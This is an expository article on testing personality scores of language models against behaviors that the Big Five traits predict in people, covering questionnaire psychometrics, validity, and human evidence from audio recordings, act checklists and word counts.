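# Human behaviors linked to the Big Five traits as tests of personality in language models

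## What would it take for a behavior to confirm a personality score?

The Big Five are five broad dimensions on which people differ: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists usually measure them with questionnaires that people answer about themselves, and they have long compared those answers with what people do. More recently, researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some have also tried to change the answers by prompting or training a model to seem, for example, more outgoing or more careful.

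Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to be extraverted by training it further on examples of extraverted writing. Before the training, the model answered "neither agree nor disagree" to the statement "I see myself as someone who is talkative". Now it answers "agree strongly". This is only one answer to one statement about talking, and nobody has yet measured how much the model talks. If the training did make the model extraverted, it should probably also write more when the task leaves the length open, and speak up more often in a group conversation. Talkative people are usually assertive as well, so the model might also press its own suggestions harder, even if no training example showed that.

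### The Big Five and their questionnaires

Psychologists derived the five dimensions by collecting people's ratings of themselves and one another on many trait words, then using factor analysis to find which ratings rise and fall together. Srivastava, in *Measuring the Big Five Personality Factors*, a guide on a University of Oregon website, stresses that the groupings are only probabilistic. Talkativeness and assertiveness both belong to extraversion because they tend to occur in the same people, but a person can be assertive and quiet. Psychologists call these narrower parts of a trait facets.

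The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 short statements that complete the phrase "I see myself as someone who...". Respondents rate each one from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The examples below come from Self Report Measures for Love and Compassion Research's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)*, a reprint of the whole inventory with its scoring key.

| Trait | Items | Agreement raises the score | Agreement lowers the score |
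|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 8 | is talkative | tends to be quiet |
| Agreeableness | 9 | is helpful and unselfish with others | is sometimes rude to others |
| Conscientiousness | 9 | does a thorough job | tends to be lazy |
| Neuroticism | 8 | worries a lot | is relaxed, handles stress well |
| Openness | 10 | has an active imagination | prefers work that is routine |

To score a trait, a researcher flips the answers to the reversed items (a 5 becomes a 1, a 4 becomes a 2) and averages all the items for that trait. The reversed items help expose a respondent who agrees with everything. Three of the eight extraversion items are reversed, so a model that answered "agree strongly" throughout would score 3.5 instead of 5. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) measure this tendency, which they call agree bias, by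 taking the average on the ordinary items and subtracting the average on the reversed items after flipping. The result is near 0 for a consistent respondent and 4 for one who strongly agrees with everything.

The IPIP-NEO is a 300-item questionnaire from the International Personality Item Pool, a public-domain collection. Each trait has 60 items, and respondents rate how accurately each item describes them. Scorers flip reversed items in the same way and, under the IPIP instructions, add up the answers, though researchers who work with models may average them instead. Some studies use the BFI-2, a 60-item revision of the BFI. Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)* lists its 15 facets and its new names for two traits, "Negative Emotionality" for neuroticism and "Open-Mindedness" for openness.

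Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, describe one careful way of giving such questionnaires to a model. Each prompt contains a short biography (one includes "I blog about salt water aquarium ownership"), an instruction, a single item and the rating scale. The researchers record the permitted answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. They present each item separately so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. Fifty biographies, five wordings of the instruction and five wordings of the scale make 1,250 simulated respondents. The researchers vary the prompts because they could not calculate correlations if the model gave identical answers every time.

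### Relating the score to a behavior

A correlation, written r, expresses how closely two measures follow a straight-line relation. It runs from -1 through 0 (no such relation) to 1. For pairs of scores x and y, with means x̄ and ȳ:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Suppose the developer trains four versions of her model, from reserved to very outgoing. Their extraversion scores are 2, 3, 4 and 5, and they write an average of 90, 60, 120 and 130 words when they join a chat. The correlation in these invented figures is r = 0.73, well above what is usual between a trait and a single behavior in people.

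What should count as a respondent is less clear for models than for people. Sühr and colleagues point out that some researchers treat a model as an individual, while others treat it as a population from which each prompt draws a different individual. For the developer, a correlation across her four versions is about the effect of training, while a correlation across 1,250 biographies is about the characters that one version can play. Finding one of these correlations doesn't guarantee finding the other. If she has only one fine-tuned model and its predecessor, she can report a difference between them but no meaningful correlation.

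Both measures also need reliability: they should put the respondents in much the same order when the developer repeats them or splits them in half. If a rewording of the scale reshuffles her four versions, their extraversion scores cannot predict much of anything. The most familiar index is Cronbach's alpha, which looks at whether the items of one scale move together:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

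Here k is the number of items. If the eight BFI extraversion items had equal variances and were perfectly correlated, the total would have 64 times the variance of a single item, and α would be 1. With uncorrelated items, it would have only 8 times that variance, and α would be 0. Serapio-García and colleagues require an α of at least 0.70, and they add two other indices because a long questionnaire can inflate α. The behavior must also be measured reliably. One chat is a poor measure of how much a model talks, and noise in the word counts will tend to hide a real relation.

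Criterion validity is how well a score predicts something outside the questionnaire that it should predict, called the criterion. To measure it, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe giving the test, obtaining an independent measure of the criterion from the same subjects, and computing the correlation. For the fine-tuned model, the criterion could be its word count in a chat. It should not be its answer to "do you write a lot?", which is more self-report. Some work on models does use self-report as the criterion. Serapio-García and colleagues took their 11 criterion scales from other questionnaires, including one about aggression for agreeableness. A good result there would show that a model's self-descriptions correlate with each other as people's do, which is worth knowing, but it would not show whether the model behaves as it describes itself.

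If the developer claims only that her score predicts word counts, she needs to report only the correlation and describe the set-up. If she claims that the score measures extraversion, she needs more evidence, because someone could object that the training simply made all replies longer. Cronbach and Meehl introduced construct validity for this situation, in which a tester interprets a score as a measure of an attribute that no single criterion defines. Their example is a test that correlates with palm sweating after bad news about an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, and only further findings can show which. For the model, the developer would want to see more initiative in group conversations as well as longer chat messages. She would also want to see no change in behavior that extraversion shouldn't affect, such as the length of a legal summary.

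Cronbach and Meehl also doubt that the criterion deserves more trust than the test. They imagine a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, and they see no reason to treat that behavior as better evidence than a pencil-and-paper sign of rigidity. A word count may be no better than the straightened blotter as evidence of a trait. When an expected correlation fails to appear, the fault may lie in the questionnaire, the behavioral measure or the idea of the trait, and the developer cannot tell which from the correlation alone.

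The developer also has to show that her measure of extraversion does not track the other four traits, a property called discriminant validity. A reply can be long because it is sociable or because it is thorough, and thoroughness belongs to conscientiousness. If word counts rise as steeply with conscientiousness scores as with extraversion scores, they are weak evidence for extraversion in particular. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed judging discriminant validity from a table of correlations among several traits, each measured in several ways. Serapio-García and colleagues apply this idea to questionnaires by requiring the correlation between two scales for the same trait to exceed the correlations with scales for other traits by at least 0.40 on average. So if IPIP-NEO extraversion correlates 0.80 with BFI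 extraversion, its average correlation with the scales for other traits can be no higher than 0.40.

### Self-description, behavior and cause

"The model is now extraverted" can mean that the model describes itself differently, that it behaves differently, or that it has a trait that causes both changes. People often treat these as the same claim, but they need different evidence.

The questionnaire directly measures only how a model describes itself. A model trained on long, chatty replies may become chatty and still rate itself 3 on "is talkative". Self-description and behavior could also both change without an underlying trait. For example, if the training examples contained both statements such as "I love meeting people" and lively conversations, the model might learn two separate habits. Versions with more training would then have higher scores and higher word counts, and the developer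 would find a strong correlation. We think taking this correlation as evidence of a trait is the easiest mistake to make with trained models, because training can raise both measures.

In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden define a test as valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They warn in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a variable which explains differences between people need not act as a cause within any one of them. Extraversion might order the developer's four versions neatly without corresponding to a mechanism inside any particular version.

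Psychologists have not clearly met this standard for people either, so it would be unfair to hold only models to it. Srivastava distinguishes the Big Five, a taxonomy of traits that go together, from theories of what causes those traits, on which psychologists disagree. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers run the tests Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

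A language model's score also may not mean what the same score means for a person. Sühr and colleagues write a simple measurement model as X = λW + ε, where X is the answers, W is the trait, λ is how strongly each answer reflects the trait, and ε is everything else. Psychologists call a test measurement invariant when the relation between trait and answers is the same in every group. Without that property, a 4.5 from the fine-tuned model is not a reason to expect it to behave like a person who scored 4.5.

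### Three ways to give a model a trait

Instead of training the model, the developer could have written a persona prompt, an instruction to be a character with given traits. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025) describes instructions to simulate a high or low level of one trait, while Serapio-García and colleagues combine 104 trait adjectives into prompts at nine levels.

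Trait fine-tuning changes those weights by training the model further on examples meant to express the trait. The effect can therefore persist when no instruction mentions personality. What the model learns depends heavily on the examples, which may be conversations, self-descriptions or both.

Activation steering changes a model's internal signals while it runs, without changing its weights. For example, Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, look for units that respond selectively to one trait's questionnaire items, then force those units' activity very high or very low. They examine which trait name the model assigns to an item, so their experiment concerns how the model handles trait concepts more than how it behaves.

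### Why more questionnaires would not help

Questionnaire items almost name the trait they measure. "Talkative" is one of the words psychologists use to define extraversion, and it is also the first item on the BFI. A persona prompt made of trait adjectives therefore largely determines the answers. Fine-tuning can do the same less visibly. If the training examples carry trait labels, or contain sentences such as "I'm always the first to start a conversation", the model can learn which answers go with extraversion without learning to act on them. This is more likely because models can often recognize what an item measures.

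The items and their scoring keys are also on the open web, so they may have been in a model's original training data. Srivastava thinks prior exposure is almost certainly less of a problem for personality inventories than for IQ tests. That seems right for people, because someone who has seen the BFI before can still report on their own habits. But a model may have learned the expected pattern of answers from text about the test, and additional questionnaires would have the same weakness.

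Behavioral tests can have a similar problem, called criterion contamination, in which the test behavior overlaps with the questionnaire or the training data, so agreement between score and behavior carries little information. If the developer trained her model on long, chatty messages, then its long, chatty messages show little more than that the training worked. She would learn more from a group planning task in which the model can either press its own suggestion or let it drop, provided that no training example showed such a choice and that extraverted people really do press harder.

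## Which behaviors go with each Big Five trait in people?

Psychologists can learn what extraverted people do by asking them or watching them. Asking is much cheaper, so a lot of the evidence comes from people who describe both their own personality and their own behavior. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the same person supplies both measures. Below, "observed" means that a recorder, a researcher or a word-counting program captured the behavior, and "reported" means that participants said how often they did it.

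### How psychologists find the behaviors

The simplest method is to give participants a list of acts, ask how often they did each one over the past month or year, and correlate the answers with their trait scores. *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality* (Buss and Craik, 1983) introduced this method. It treats a trait as a category of acts with fuzzy edges, in which some acts are better examples than others, much as a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. For Buss and Craik, a trait only summarizes how often a person does such acts and does not explain them. If they are right, sociable acts cannot reveal a hidden extraversion, because extraversion is just the tendency to do them. Borsboom and colleagues set a much stricter requirement, that an attribute must cause the test scores.

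In the original version of the method, researchers begin with acts that they expect to express a trait. In *Act-Frequency Signatures of the Big Five*, Chapman and Goldberg (2017) instead began with 400 everyday acts, chosen to cover as much of ordinary life as possible, and looked for those that correlated with each trait. They asked 765 people in a community sample how often they had done each act, from never in their lives to 15 or more times in the past year. About 100 of the 2,000 correlations between acts and traits would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, so Chapman and Goldberg controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the accepted findings. In *Behaviors Predict Outcomes Better Than the Big Five*, Elleman, Condon and Revelle (2017) similarly used 200 acts and listed the ten that correlated most strongly with each trait.

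People forget what they did last spring, and someone who thinks of herself as sociable may remember more parties than she attended. A checklist also leaves out things nobody counts, such as sighing. *Laying Personality BARE*, a 2020 paper built around 425 self-reported act frequencies, treats them as another measure of personality that can supplement ordinary questionnaire items. That use is sensible, but because act frequencies are themselves a measure of personality, they are a poor criterion for testing questionnaires.

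There is some evidence that the acts on a checklist can express a trait outside the culture where researchers wrote the list. In *Culture and the Behavioral Manifestations of Traits*, Church, Katigbak and colleagues (2007) asked 176 American and 195 Filipino students about acts from the past month. The acts for a given trait correlated with each other about as strongly in one group as in the other.

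Diaries shorten the period that people have to remember. For *How Do Personality Traits Manifest in Daily Life of Older Adults?*, Lindner, Aschwanden and colleagues (2021) asked 136 people aged 60 to 91 every evening for ten days which of 50 acts they had done that day. Their Daily Behavior Checklist has ten acts per trait, including "went out to socialize" for extraversion. For *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) asked 374 people seven times a day for a week what they had been doing in the past 15 minutes. They were studying personal values, not the Big Five, but an open question like theirs can record acts that a checklist leaves out. Both methods still rely on what participants report, and a week or two will miss rare behavior.

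The wording of a diary also affects how strongly its entries correlate with traits. Lindner and colleagues cite earlier studies of younger people in which traits correlated 0.18 to 0.56 with repeated ratings during daily life. Those ratings typically used adjectives such as "energetic" and "warm", which are close to questionnaire items. When Hudson and Roberts used the Daily Behavior Checklist instead, the standardized regression coefficients, which are similar but not identical to correlations, ranged only from 0.13 for disagreeable acts to 0.27 for neurotic ones. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but some of the higher figures probably come from people applying similar words to themselves twice.

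A recorder can measure behavior without relying on the participant's judgment. For *Personality in Its Natural Habitat* (2006), Mehl, Gosling and Pennebaker had 96 college students wear the Electronically Activated Recorder for two days. The device records snippets of sound, and the wearer can't tell when it is on. Research assistants then transcribe the speech and code each snippet for details such as whether the person is alone, laughing or arguing. *'Personality in Its Natural Habitat' Revisited* (Tackman, Baranski and colleagues, 2020) pooled recordings of 462 adults from four later projects. The recorders in those projects ran for 30 or 50 seconds every 9 or 12 minutes, capturing 5% to 10% of waking hours.

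These are the best observations of everyday behavior available for all five traits, but they have limits. A sound recorder does not pick up reading, tidying a desk or sending a kind email. Three of the four projects recorded only at weekends, when many people are not at work. The participants were also unusual. They were in a meditation trial or a study of healthy aging, living with a partner who had breast cancer, or recovering from a separation.

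The average age of the four groups ranged from 34 to 76, and Tackman and colleagues kept the differences between groups in their analysis because they wanted relations that hold across a broad population. But a difference between groups can produce a correlation on its own. For example, if the older participants were both calmer and less often in a car, neuroticism would correlate with time spent in a car in the pooled data even if it did not within any one group.

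In a laboratory session, everyone faces the same situation, such as a conversation with a stranger, and trained observers count or rate what each person does. An economic game is a stricter version in which participants decide how much money to keep and how much to share, so nobody has to interpret the behavior. Both methods give everyone the same opportunity to act, which is an advantage over the recorder, since people who spend their day alone have little chance to talk. But participants usually know they are being studied, and Chapman and Goldberg point out that such work tends to cover few behaviors over a short period.

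Finally, researchers can analyze what people write or say. The usual program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), looks up each word in a dictionary whose categories include negative emotion, work and first-person pronouns, then calculates the percentage of words in each category. *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment* (Koutsoumpis et al., 2022) combines data from 31 samples, with 85,724 people in total, on how 52 of these categories relate to the Big Five. The counting is objective, and few people pay attention to which pronouns they use. But a program that looks up single words will miss irony, and averaging hundreds of words in a category can hide one word's strong relation to a trait.

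Many of the figures in that meta-analysis come in two forms. The raw correlation is r, and ρ is an estimate of what r would be if the questionnaire were perfectly reliable:

ρ = r / √(reliability of the questionnaire)

For example, a raw correlation of 0.08 becomes 0.10 when the reliability is 0.64. The correlations below for particular word categories are raw, so they can be compared with those from the recorder.

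### Extraversion: how much more do extraverts talk?

Extraverts talk more when recorded, but the difference is modest. Tackman and colleagues found that extraversion correlated 0.28 with the number of words spoken and 0.20 with the share of recordings in which the person was talking. The lower figure is probably the better guide, because the word count is a total that isn't adjusted for the number of recordings. The average number of usable recordings per person ranged from about 180 in one group to 392 in another, so some people had more chances to add to their total.

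One way to see what these numbers mean is to pick two people at random and ask how often the more extraverted one is also the more talkative one. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the answer is approximately

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This gives 56% for r = 0.20 and 59% for r = 0.28, compared with 50% if extraversion and talking were unrelated. A guess about a person's extraversion based on one weekend of talk would be wrong very often.

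Time spent talking also does little to distinguish extraverted people from neurotic people. Neuroticism correlated 0.19 with the same share of recordings, practically the same figure as for extraversion. Tackman and colleagues suggest that neurotic people may rely more on others for emotional support.

Extraversion was almost unrelated to word count in the samples of text and transcribed speech that Koutsoumpis and colleagues combined. Across 25 samples and about 84,000 people, the correlation was 0.03, lower than the correlation for openness (0.06). This may be partly because the tasks often left people little choice about length. One survey, for example, asked for 100 to 200 words about an election. The developer in the earlier example, who wanted to use message length as a sign of extraversion, would therefore be relying on a finding about free conversation that may not carry over to writing.

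Extraverts in the recordings also spent more time expressing affection (r = 0.22), gossiping (0.19), talking on the phone (0.16) and laughing (0.14). They used more social words in speech (0.16), though this correlation was only 0.07 in the meta-analysis by Koutsoumpis and colleagues. Results for positive emotion words are less consistent. Their use correlated with extraversion at 0.06 in the meta-analysis, but Tackman and colleagues found no such link in everyday speech, possibly because their participants showed good cheer by laughing instead.

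Correlations are larger when people report their own acts. According to a summary by Skimina and colleagues, the ten acts that Elleman, Condon and Revelle found most strongly related to extraversion had an average correlation of 0.36 with it, the highest average for any trait. Planning a party was related to both extraversion and agreeableness. The 0.36 average is probably too high, because participants reported both their traits and their acts, and the ten largest of 200 correlations will usually include some that were large partly by chance.

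None of this directly shows whether extraverted people press their own suggestions harder in a group, an assumption behind the developer's planning task. The closest evidence is that expressing anger or frustration correlated 0.16 with extraversion in the recordings. This correlation came from assertiveness (0.18), while activity, a facet that covers energy and enthusiasm, had almost no correlation (0.01). It seems reasonable to expect assertive people to argue for their own plans, but expressing anger at home is a rather different behavior.

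### Conscientiousness: do conscientious people keep to the rules?

The BFI has no items about following rules, although rule-following is a common example of conscientious behavior. Its conscientiousness items measure two facets, self-discipline ("perseveres until the task is finished") and order ("tends to be disorganized", reverse-scored). Its compliance facet belongs to agreeableness and covers forgiving people and not starting quarrels. The longer IPIP-NEO includes a dutifulness facet, so a test of rule-following may turn out differently depending on which questionnaire provides the conscientiousness score.

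The recordings do show that people high in conscientiousness do fewer things that others disapprove of. Tackman and colleagues found that conscientious people spent less time blaming others (r = -0.19), swore less (-0.17), spent less time intoxicated (-0.15) and complained less (-0.13). The meta-analysis by Koutsoumpis and colleagues also found that they swore less, with a correlation of -0.10. That analysis covers many more people, so -0.10 is probably the safer estimate for language in general.

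Tackman and colleagues interpret some of these results as a sign of impulse control and others as a wish to follow social norms. The two are hard to tell apart from a recording. A person who doesn't swear may rarely feel like swearing rather than be following a rule, and none of these behaviors involves an explicit instruction to ignore or obey. A more direct test of rule-following would be an act such as paying the full fare when one could get away with not paying. Skimina and colleagues give this example, but they treat it as an expression of a personal value, conformity to rules, which they measure separately from personality traits.

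The observed evidence supports a weak link between conscientiousness and respectable conduct, with correlations of about 0.10 to 0.19, but offers little information about whether conscientious people obey stated rules. Neuroticism is more strongly linked to the opposite conduct, with correlations of 0.31 for blaming others, 0.22 for swearing and 0.20 for being intoxicated, so a person who never swears may be calm rather than conscientious.

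The evidence that conscientious people attend to work is more consistent, though the correlations are no larger. They used more words about work both in recorded speech (r = 0.13) and in the combined language samples (0.06), where they also used more words about time and achievement (0.06 each). Among the nine acts that Chapman and Goldberg linked to conscientiousness, those involving work and procrastination were associated with low scores, as one would expect, although these acts were reported rather than observed.

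What counts as conscientious behavior also depends on a person's role. In the 2006 recordings of college students, the conscientious ones spent more time in class but less time at paid jobs. Tackman and colleagues think this is because a job takes time away from studying. If so, spending more time at work could be a sign of high conscientiousness in one sample and low conscientiousness in another. A researcher who uses a behavior as a sign of a trait in a new group has to check that it serves the same purpose there.

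### Agreeableness

Agreeable people use hostile language less often, and this is the best-supported finding for the trait. In the meta-analysis by Koutsoumpis and colleagues, agreeableness correlated -0.11 with anger words and -0.09 with swearing. In the daily recordings, the correlations were -0.10 and -0.11. Such close agreement between a very large collection of mixed texts and a much smaller set of recorded conversations is reassuring. Correlations with positive language were similar in size. Agreeable people used more positive emotion words in the meta-analysis (0.09) and expressed gratitude more often in the recordings (0.13).

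Some of these averages differ between men and women. Tackman and colleagues found that agreeable women swore less than other women (r = -0.17), while agreeable men swore about as much as other men (r = 0.03). The correlation between agreeableness and gratitude was 0.26 among men but only 0.02 among women. The researchers connect the swearing result to stricter expectations about how women should speak. Such explanations are plausible, but only about 5% of the gender comparisons across all five traits were statistically significant, roughly what chance would produce at the usual threshold. About half of the significant differences involved agreeableness, so they may be more credible for that trait.

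The other evidence linking behaviors to agreeableness is weak. Chapman and Goldberg found only six acts out of 400 that clearly went with it, the fewest for any trait. Tackman and colleagues could check six agreeableness findings from the 2006 recordings, and only the one about swearing held up. The Daily Behavior Checklist measures disagreeable acts instead of agreeable ones, and in the work that Lindner and colleagues cite, its link to agreeableness was weaker than its links to the other four traits.

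One likely reason is that the BFI defines agreeableness partly through helping and unselfishness, which a sound recorder is badly suited to picking up. Economic games can measure willingness to sacrifice money or time more directly than any count of polite words, because thanking someone requires no sacrifice. A person's tone may well not match their generosity, so a low count of angry words should not be treated as a measure of the whole trait.

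### Neuroticism

In the recordings, neuroticism had more behavioral correlates than any other trait. Tackman and colleagues counted 51, compared with 36 for extraversion and about six expected by chance. Several of the more robust ones involve negative emotion. Neurotic people blamed others more (r = 0.31), expressed more anger or frustration (0.23), used more negative emotion words (0.23) and complained more (0.17). In the full sample, the correlation with blaming was the only one for any trait above 0.30, which the researchers regard as large.

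Koutsoumpis and colleagues confirm the link with language but found it about half as strong. They scored the trait as emotional stability, so the signs are reversed here. Neuroticism correlated 0.11 with negative emotion words, 0.09 with anxiety words and 0.09 with "I" and related pronouns. Anxiety words may be the most useful of the three for identifying neuroticism in particular, because they correlated only -0.03 with conscientiousness and -0.02 with agreeableness. For negative emotion words, those correlations were -0.10 and -0.08.

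The evidence for neuroticism from checklists of acts is much weaker. In the study by Elleman, Condon and Revelle, the ten acts most strongly correlated with emotional stability had an average correlation of only 0.18, the lowest average for any of the five traits. Skimina and colleagues mention one unsurprising result from Chapman and Goldberg's list, that emotionally stable people took fewer tranquilizers.

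The two methods seem to disagree because they capture different things. Neuroticism consists more of feelings than of behavior, as Lindner and colleagues note from earlier work, whereas extraversion and conscientiousness consist more of behavior. A checklist of hobbies and errands captures few feelings, while recordings capture sighs, complaints and raised voices. A researcher using only a checklist might therefore conclude that neuroticism hardly shows in behavior, while one using only recordings might think it shows more than any other trait.

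Neurotic people also expressed more affection (0.27) and spent more time with friends and acquaintances (0.19), so not all of the recorded correlates are negative. The finding about talking is less certain, because neurotic students spoke fewer words than others in the 2006 study, but neurotic adults spoke more in the larger sample.

### Openness

Openness shows mainly in how people put sentences together. In the recordings, its strongest links all came from the word-counting program rather than from the behaviors that assistants coded by ear. Open people used fewer common verbs (r = -0.22), fewer words about the present (-0.19), fewer negations such as "not" and "never" (-0.17) and fewer personal pronouns (-0.16), but more articles (0.13). The meta-analysis by Koutsoumpis and colleagues also linked openness to using more articles (0.08), and to using more words longer than six letters (0.09).

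These grammatical habits probably reflect a style that focuses more on things and ideas than on people and events. "The causes of the war" has two articles and no verb, while "she says she's not coming" has three verbs or auxiliaries, two pronouns and a negation. But education and topic would also affect these counts, so treating the number of articles as a direct sign of curiosity would be rash.

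The checklist links openness to many more behaviors than the recordings do. Chapman and Goldberg found 26 acts that went with Intellect, more than for any other trait. Intellect is the name some questionnaires use for a trait close to openness. Many intellectual and artistic pastimes are quiet, which may be why people report them on a checklist but a recorder doesn't pick them up. For the same reason, most of the evidence for what open people do, as opposed to how they speak, comes from people's reports rather than from observation.

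### Odd correlates, and why intuition is a poor guide

Some of the most reliable links Chapman and Goldberg found were unexpected. Extraversion went with telling dirty jokes, agreeableness with singing in the shower, and Intellect with lounging around the house without clothes on. The recordings also showed unexpected links. Conscientious people spent more time eating and drinking (r = 0.22), a stronger relation than any of the expected ones for that trait, and agreeable people spent less time outdoors (r = -0.17).

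Such findings are easy to explain afterwards. Tackman and colleagues suggest, for example, that self-disciplined people may plan proper meals, but if the correlation had been negative, someone could have said that self-disciplined people don't snack. The finding about lounging undressed also rests on self-report, so people who score high on Intellect may do it more often, or they may only be more willing to admit it.

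People also make the opposite mistake of seeing traits where there are none. Koutsoumpis and colleagues compared how people's word use relates to their self-reported traits and to observers' ratings of them. Together, the 52 word categories explained 38.5% of the variation in observers' ratings but only 5.1% in self-reports. Only 20 of the 260 possible links between a trait and a word category appeared in both. Observers clearly form strong impressions from language, but most of the cues they use do not match how people describe themselves.

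Tentative words and swearing were both weakly related to how open observers thought people were, but had almost no relation to self-reported openness. Observers rated people as more open if they used tentative words such as "perhaps" (r = 0.13, compared with 0.01 for self-reports) and less open if they swore (-0.10, compared with 0.02). The observer figures come from only five studies, and self-reports are an imperfect measure of personality. Still, a researcher who used "sounds thoughtful and hedges a lot" as a behavioral test of openness would be choosing something that makes people seem open, with little evidence that open people do it.

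Intuition is still a reasonable source of candidate behaviors, as long as someone then checks them against data from people. The judges of the 2006 recordings heard only snippets of sound, but their ideas about which behaviors go with which traits were generally accurate, especially for extraversion. Many acts on Chapman and Goldberg's list were also unsurprising.

A single study is not enough of a check, however. Tackman and colleagues were able to retest 20 of the 2006 findings using comparable measures in a larger sample, and only eight replicated. Extraversion had the highest rate, with three out of four. The correlations that replicated were almost always smaller than before. Chapman and Goldberg also found that the frequency of many acts did not rise or fall steadily with the trait. If only the most extraverted people tell dirty jokes often, for instance, a correlation will describe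 the relation badly, and a comparison between low and average scorers might show no difference.

The safest behaviors to test in a language model are those that follow from the trait's definition and that more than one method has linked to the trait in people. Contamination would be less of a concern with odd correlates, because training examples written to sound open or agreeable are unlikely to contain them. But odd correlates need firmer evidence in people first, and several of the oddest require a body.

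The table lists the better-supported links and a few weak ones for comparison. "Recorder" refers to the 462 adults in the pooled recordings, and "word counts" refers to the 25 samples (83,000 to 84,000 people) with self-reported traits.

| Trait | Behavior | r | Method and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Share of recordings spent talking | 0.20 | Observed: recorder, Tackman and colleagues |
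| Extraversion | Number of words spoken | 0.28 | Observed: recorder, Tackman and colleagues |
| Extraversion | Length of text or transcript | 0.03 | Observed: word counts, Koutsoumpis and colleagues |
| Extraversion | Ten strongest of 200 acts, average | 0.36 | Reported: checklist, Elleman and colleagues |
| Conscientiousness | Blaming others | -0.19 | Observed: recorder, Tackman and colleagues |
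| Conscientiousness | Swearing in speech | -0.17 | Observed: recorder, Tackman and colleagues |
| Conscientiousness | Swear words | -0.10 | Observed: word counts, Koutsoumpis and colleagues |
| Conscientiousness | Words about work | 0.06 | Observed: word counts, Koutsoumpis and colleagues |
| Agreeableness | Expressing gratitude | 0.13 | Observed: recorder, Tackman and colleagues |
| Agreeableness | Anger words | -0.11 | Observed: word counts, Koutsoumpis and colleagues |
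| Neuroticism | Blaming others | 0.31 | Observed: recorder, Tackman and colleagues |
| Neuroticism | Negative emotion words in speech | 0.23 | Observed: recorder, Tackman and colleagues |
| Neuroticism | Anxiety words | 0.09 | Observed: word counts, Koutsoumpis and colleagues |
| Neuroticism | Ten strongest of 200 acts, average size | 0.18 | Reported: checklist, Elleman and colleagues |
| Openness | Common verbs in speech | -0.22 | Observed: recorder, Tackman and colleagues |
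| Openness | Words longer than six letters | 0.09 | Observed: word counts, Koutsoumpis and colleagues |
| Openness | Articles | 0.08 | Observed: word counts, Koutsoumpis and colleagues |

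## How well do traits predict behavior in people?

When researchers record what people do instead of asking them, a Big Five score seldom correlates above 0.30 with any single behavior. Psychologists disagreed for decades about what such small correlations mean. If traits hardly affect behavior, a language model whose behavior doesn't match its questionnaire score is not so different from a person. But if a single behavior is a poor measure of a trait, researchers need a better test of the model before they can draw a conclusion.

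### The person–situation debate

Walter Mischel started the dispute in 1968 with *Personality and Assessment*, which reviewed research on whether personality measures predict behavior. He found that correlations between questionnaire scores and behavior usually fell between 0.20 and 0.30, and psychologists came to treat 0.30 as the upper limit. He also found that a person's behavior in one situation poorly predicted their behavior in another. For instance, a child who cheats on a school test may be honest about money. Mischel concluded that psychologists gave too much weight to broad traits and too little to situations.

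A correlation of 0.30 means that the trait accounts for 9% of the variation in the behavior (0.30 squared). Other traits, moods and measurement error contribute to the remaining 91%, so it can't all be attributed to the situation.

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that the studies behind the ceiling had measured behavior badly, because they typically compared a questionnaire of many items with one act on one occasion. A single conversation is a poor measure of talkativeness for the same reason that a single questionnaire item is a poor measure of extraversion. Epstein compared people's behavior across days and found that behavior on one day predicted behavior on another poorly, but an average over many days predicted an average over many other days well.

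Mischel did not think this settled the matter. Averaging a student's punctuality over thirty lectures shows that the student is stable over time in one kind of situation, but not that a punctual student also keeps tidy notes and returns borrowed books, as a broad trait such as conscientiousness implies. We think Epstein was right that single acts are unreliable, and Mischel was right that an average supports a claim about a broad trait only if the acts in it are varied.

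### What averaging does to a correlation

Suppose that each of n acts correlates r with a trait, and that any two of the acts correlate q with each other on average. Put the trait and every act on a scale with a variance of 1. The sum of the acts then has a covariance of nr with the trait. Its variance is n + n(n − 1)q, because each act contributes its own variance and each pair contributes whatever the two acts share. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the variance gives the correlation between the trait and the sum, which is also its correlation with the average:

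correlation with the average = r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)q)

If r = 0.15, q = 0.10 and n = 20, the numerator is 0.15 × 4.47 = 0.67, the denominator is √2.9 = 1.70, and the correlation is about 0.39. A trait that explains about 2% of the variation in each act therefore explains roughly 15% of the variation in the average of twenty acts.

The gain depends heavily on q. In the table, r stays at 0.15, and only the number of acts and how strongly they correlate with each other vary.

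| Number of acts | q = 0.10 | q = 0.30 | q = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| No limit | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

Acts that agree less with each other give a better average because averaging removes only what the acts do not share. With q = 0.80, the acts are nearly twenty copies of one act, so whatever makes that act a poor sign of the trait remains in the average. With q = 0.10, each act has its own peculiarities, and these largely cancel. As n grows, the correlation levels off at r/√q.

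The calculation also assumes that every act is related to the trait. If half of the twenty acts were unrelated to it, the average r would be 0.075. With q still at 0.10, the correlation with the average would fall to about 0.20, and collecting more acts chosen just as badly would not make up for the loss.

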